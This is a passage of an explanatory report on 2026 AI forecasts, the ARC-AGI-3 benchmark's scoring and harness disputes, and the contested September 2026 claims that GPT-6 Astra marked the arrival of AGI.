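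This result is quite sensitive to the starting speed-up. Anthropic's employees had estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times, while a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR itself thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the forecast arrival of the automated coder by a year, to May 2029.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their own model in August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

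All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. This is roughly an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to have. Before the revision, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

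They name METR's estimate as the largest single reason, and support it with several other calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
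| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

Several of these methods rely on information from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR was also unsure of its figure and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The model that gave the earliest date had just been badly wrong, and its authors had not worked out why. If its assumptions are at fault, even the runs that happen to match November's figure may be wrong about what comes next. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

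They were still right to take the estimate seriously, because it measures whether AI is speeding up AI research. The revision came out ten days before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof did not influence it.

Wording again explains part of the gap between this forecast and the last large survey's forecast of 2047. The AI Futures Project takes AI that outperforms top experts to mean AI that can automate all white-collar work, so it doesn't have to do physical work such as folding laundry or wiring a house. The older survey question covered every task and required machines to do the work more cheaply as well as better, yet researchers in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would meet that standard by 2027.

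The two groups disagree more deeply about the order of events. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task before they could replace AI researchers, which is impossible if taken literally. The AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to be among the first workers replaced, and other workers to be replaced soon after as a result.

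## ARC-AGI-3 and the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

In September 2026, while forecasters were still arguing over when human-level AI would arrive, two executives announced that it had. Much of the case rested on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which was saturated just over five months after its launch. The best AI models scored below 1% in March, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software around the model.

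### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates Chollet's 2019 definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems nobody designed or trained it for. The first two versions of his test used puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. AI models eventually did well on both, and the foundation suspects that some had been trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 attempted the second version, it named the right colour for each number in the data without being told which number stood for which colour.

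ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and bump into each other. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

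ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results in two sentences: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts to find out why. In one game, Opus identified by its fourth move that a certain key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured paint. It never combined these findings to work out that it could rotate the container and then dip it to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for the arcade game Breakout. In a third game, Opus cleared the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level because it applied the same theory.

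### Counting moves

A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI needs to complete it. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The foundation chose this rule so that a program could not do well by blindly trying everything.

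Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An AI that completed the first four of the five levels (80%), but took twice as many actions as the baseline on each, would get 25% of 10/15, or about 17%.

In practice the rule is even harsher. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), official tests save money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 would be cut off after 50 and get nothing, and the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. As with all-or-nothing scoring, a steady improvement can look like a leap. If a system improves from needing six times as many actions as a person to needing the same number, its score rises from 0% to 100%.

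### Who scored 100%

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among about ten members of the public who were playing the game for the first time. In April 2026 the foundation replaced it with the median result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the "upper" median, so if four people complete a level, the third-best result sets the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the main reason for the change, since in at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. The foundation also let a model earn up to 115% on a level, so that one poor level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game.

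The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point at the time. The choice of baseline matters more for a system that finishes most games, but Astra would probably have done well under the old rule too, since it needed only about half as many actions as the median player.

Under both rules, the baseline includes only people who completed the level. "Humans score 100%" means that each game in the benchmark was finished by at least two people. The foundation ensured this by testing 414 candidate games and rejecting or revising those that too few people could finish.

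A typical player did much worse. The foundation published the results of 342 attempts at the 25 demonstration games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) used the same records to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48%.

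Both figures can be right, because one describes what people can do collectively and the other what one person usually does. But they are easy to confuse, as when The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* said that humans "reliably score >90%". On the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had arranged its statistics to get a striking result. That goes too far, since the foundation described how it chose the games and released the records OpenAI used for its estimate, and the gap at launch was enormous on either figure. The choice of figure became important only once models were scoring 30% or 40%, because it then determined whether they seemed well short of people or about to overtake them.

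The 48% is also not an upper limit on what untrained people can do. The testers received a fixed $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and only $5 for each game they finished, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game. The figure also may not apply to the semi-private games that produced the headline scores. The launch paper describes these games as harder than the demonstration games, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as easier.

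### From 0.4% to 99.9%

| Model | What carried over between moves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | visible notes | semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | visible notes | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | visible notes | demonstration | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | private reasoning and summaries | demonstration | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | visible notes | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | private reasoning and summaries | semi-private | 99.9% |

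GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. When OpenAI's researchers examined its attempts, they blamed two features of the harness for the score.

Models like Sol produce private reasoning before they answer. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the plans behind them. It had to work the game out again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, which it calls compaction, summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,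 while it wrote a sixth as much. Its score went from about a quarter of OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester to four-fifths.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, when its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms, in order. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had never gone from noticing what a key does to writing down how the game works.

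The foundation had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more moves than a person. It acknowledged that this was wrong, at least for the best models, which, once they understand a game, need about as many moves as people do.

People still learn the games for far less money. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The score doesn't include cost or thinking time, which is reasonable for measuring how much experience a player needs, but a company choosing between a person and an AI would care about both.

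It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond games of this kind. Astra scored much higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but only 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The index may miss some improvements, since Astra did much better than Sol at controlling robots, for instance. But a general ability to learn new skills should show up in more than one place, and if it doesn't, part of the gain may be specific to such games. The launch paper had warned that developers could train a model on many artificial games resembling the real ones, which is roughly what the foundation believes happened with its earlier puzzles.

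### What each harness measures

The foundation calls its minimal setup the "standard harness" and the setup with OpenAI's settings the "provider adapter." The standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same plain interface and must choose for themselves which notes to keep. The provider adapter shows how well a model plays when it uses the memory features its maker designed for it.

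The foundation started with the plain version because a harness can contain a good deal of its designers' intelligence, and the foundation wanted to measure the model's. While developing the benchmark, it hired researchers to build more elaborate harnesses around three of the games, then tried these on games the researchers had not seen. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation also argued that a real AGI would not need human help with a new task.

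OpenAI replied that every test measures some combination of a model and its settings. Its models learn to play, code and write with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way, so removing that reasoning tests them in a condition that never otherwise occurs.

Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered it fair to use general settings that any customer can switch on. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company uses different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

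The standard harness still seems better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the adapter seems better for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. An odd result in the foundation's own table supports using the adapter for that second comparison. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% when set to reason a little and 35.2% when set not to reason at all. With private reasoning switched off, it may have reasoned in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

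OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote explaining that Astra had run in a different harness. Many readers and journalists missed the footnote. The news site The Next Web repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and relied on it again in a later article. It then published a correction, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

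That is still an eightfold gain, and the correction's headline overcorrects. The same two settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the demonstration games. If they had helped by the same proportion on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22% there, compared with Astra's 99.9%. Reaching Astra's score therefore required improvements to both the model and the harness.

OpenAI had also reported the best result at any reasoning level. Astra scored 99.9% at a lower level and 98.6% in the adapter at its highest, and a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the 98.6% figure. The difference hardly matters here, but picking the highest of several runs always inflates a model's score a little, and this matters more on tests where the runs are further apart.

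### The declarations

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept."

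Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, congratulated OpenAI on X on 6 September, writing, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the rest of his message was about the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. It also noted that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that had built the data centre in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's chief executive had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI".

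OpenAI's charter has for years defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Performance on games without instructions is poor evidence that a system meets this definition. OpenAI's launch figures included more relevant tests, such as AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%. Even Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A system could fail to be a good researcher at Epoch and still outperform people at most paid work, but nobody at the launch showed that Astra did.

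The ARC Prize Foundation accepted that Astra had reached human parity on its benchmark and called this "a major milestone", but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the games measure one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to something new, and that there will probably never be a single test for something called "general".

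AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition of AGI or named a test for it, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Alan Turing proposed conversation, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed doing the jobs people are paid for, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed having a robot walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. For some of these tests, including Turing's, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and no one had directly tested Astra on many of the abilities involved.

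The society also raised the problem that people can credit one system with another's achievements. In the same days, OpenAI presented its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. A stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had only helped check it, but people naturally took the result as further evidence for Astra. If one system proves theorems, a second plays unfamiliar games and a third drives a car, the industry as a whole may have a very broad range of abilities without any one system being general.

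### Whether the critics moved the criterion

Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accused Marcus and other independent critics of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence.

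The charge is partly fair. Marcus helped develop a definition of AGI, published in 2025, with a team that included Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio. It divides intelligence into ten areas, based on research into human abilities, and compares a model with a well-educated adult. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57% on it. In his reply to Huang, however, Marcus used a different standard, ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They had agreed that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. One of the tasks is to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, which very few well-educated adults have done.

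Marcus had named these tasks before he saw Astra's results, though, just as Hofstadter had named music before computers won at chess. But he had two criteria on record and chose the harder one. He could have avoided suspicion by saying how Astra did on both. Another task on his list is to learn almost any new video game within hours, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are surely good evidence that Astra can do that.

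The foundation's record is better. It had said from the start that its benchmarks measure the gap between AI and people, that the gap moves as AI improves, and that it would keep writing new tests. But it drew conclusions from failure much more readily than from success. When it published the human results in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

An observer can consistently hold that an AGI would have to pass a test and that other systems might pass it too. But if failing the test is evidence against AGI, passing it must be evidence for AGI, even if it is weaker. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is an AGI, that an AGI would pass with 95% probability, and that a system short of AGI would pass with 30% probability. If the system fails, the chance that it is an AGI drops to under 1%. If it passes, the chance rises to 0.095/(0.095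 + 0.27), or about 26%. After a pass, the observer can rightly say "this isn't proof", but can't keep the estimate at 10%. The foundation called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", which seems about right.

For its next benchmark, the foundation is considering how to test for "open-ended innovation" and for AI that improves itself. Until now it has relied on tests that ordinary people pass and AI fails, and once nobody can design another, that method has no gap left to measure. Many ordinary people would fail a test of innovation, so Forrester's complaint would also apply to the foundation if it used such a test to argue that AI still falls short of human level.

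People who announce AGI have also changed their criteria, usually by not stating any. Brockman's "spiritual concept" is a much easier standard to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter.

### A concept that blurs at close range

People who have kept to one idea of AGI all along still disagree about whether it has arrived, so moving goalposts aren't the whole explanation. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to several people who had thought about the question for years.

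Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI arrived years ago. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already general, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were not very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. A 2026 article in *Nature* also argued that AGI already existed. On this view, Astra was an improvement on earlier AGI.

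Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI long before companies adopted the term, thinks AGI has not arrived. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

None of them had to change their criteria for AGI to reach these conclusions. Agüera y Arcas looks for breadth, Bach for the ability to learn from little data, and Goertzel, it seems, for originality. In the 1990s nobody had to choose between these qualities, because no machine had any of them and everybody assumed they would arrive together, as they more or less do in people. In AI they have instead developed unevenly.

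Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the approach to AGI with a road trip to a city. From far away, the city is a dot on the map, and everyone in the car can agree on how far there is to go. Closer in, the city has outer suburbs, a ring road, a boundary sign and a centre, so the passengers can disagree about whether they have arrived even when they agree on exactly where the car is. Their disagreement doesn't mean that anyone is being dishonest or that the city doesn't exist.

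This fits the September dispute better than the goalpost explanation does, though not perfectly. The passengers in September disagreed about where the car was, since some thought Astra had scored 99.9% and others 62.7%. Better information largely settled that part of the argument. The single road also brings back the idea that intelligence has a single scale. A closer match might be several cars travelling to different parts of the city, with one car having arrived in 2023 and another still on the motorway.

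If AI systems keep improving, they will eventually meet everyone's definition of AGI. But the years between meeting the first definition and meeting the last could be important. Two people who both forecast "AGI by 2030" may expect very different things, and one may already count the forecast as fulfilled. The term was useful for describing a distant goal, but for a particular model, a description such as "plays unfamiliar games as economically as a typical person, at 25 times the cost" is more informative.

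### When money depended on the word

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, could not leave AGI vague because their contract depended on it. Microsoft had paid for rights to OpenAI's technology, but its licence covered only systems short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached. The board could therefore end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI, even though no accepted test for it existed. An early declaration would have benefited OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.

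In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so Microsoft had much less to lose from the panel's decision.

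With large sums at stake, the two companies changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached and reduced the consequences of that decision, rather than publishing a sharper definition. This was sensible, since a panel would have faced the same disagreement as Agüera y Arcas and Bach, and whichever company lost could have found eminent researchers to say the panel was wrong.

By the launch of Astra in September 2026, even the panel had become irrelevant. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman, the company's president, replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He could therefore tell journalists that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI without raising the question of whether it owed Microsoft less money, which he could hardly have done a year earlier.

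That makes the statement weaker evidence than it would have been under the old contract, though not because Brockman was insincere. A company checks a claim carefully if making it would bring in an expert panel and a dispute with Microsoft, but it doesn't need to take that care when the claim has no such consequences and attracts attention to a new product. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Huang, who sells the chips, risked no more by making his claim. Investors had the most reason to assess it, but they seem to have taken little notice. The headline of Roytburg's (2026) report for Fortune begins *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* and ends by referring to "why the market doesn't care".
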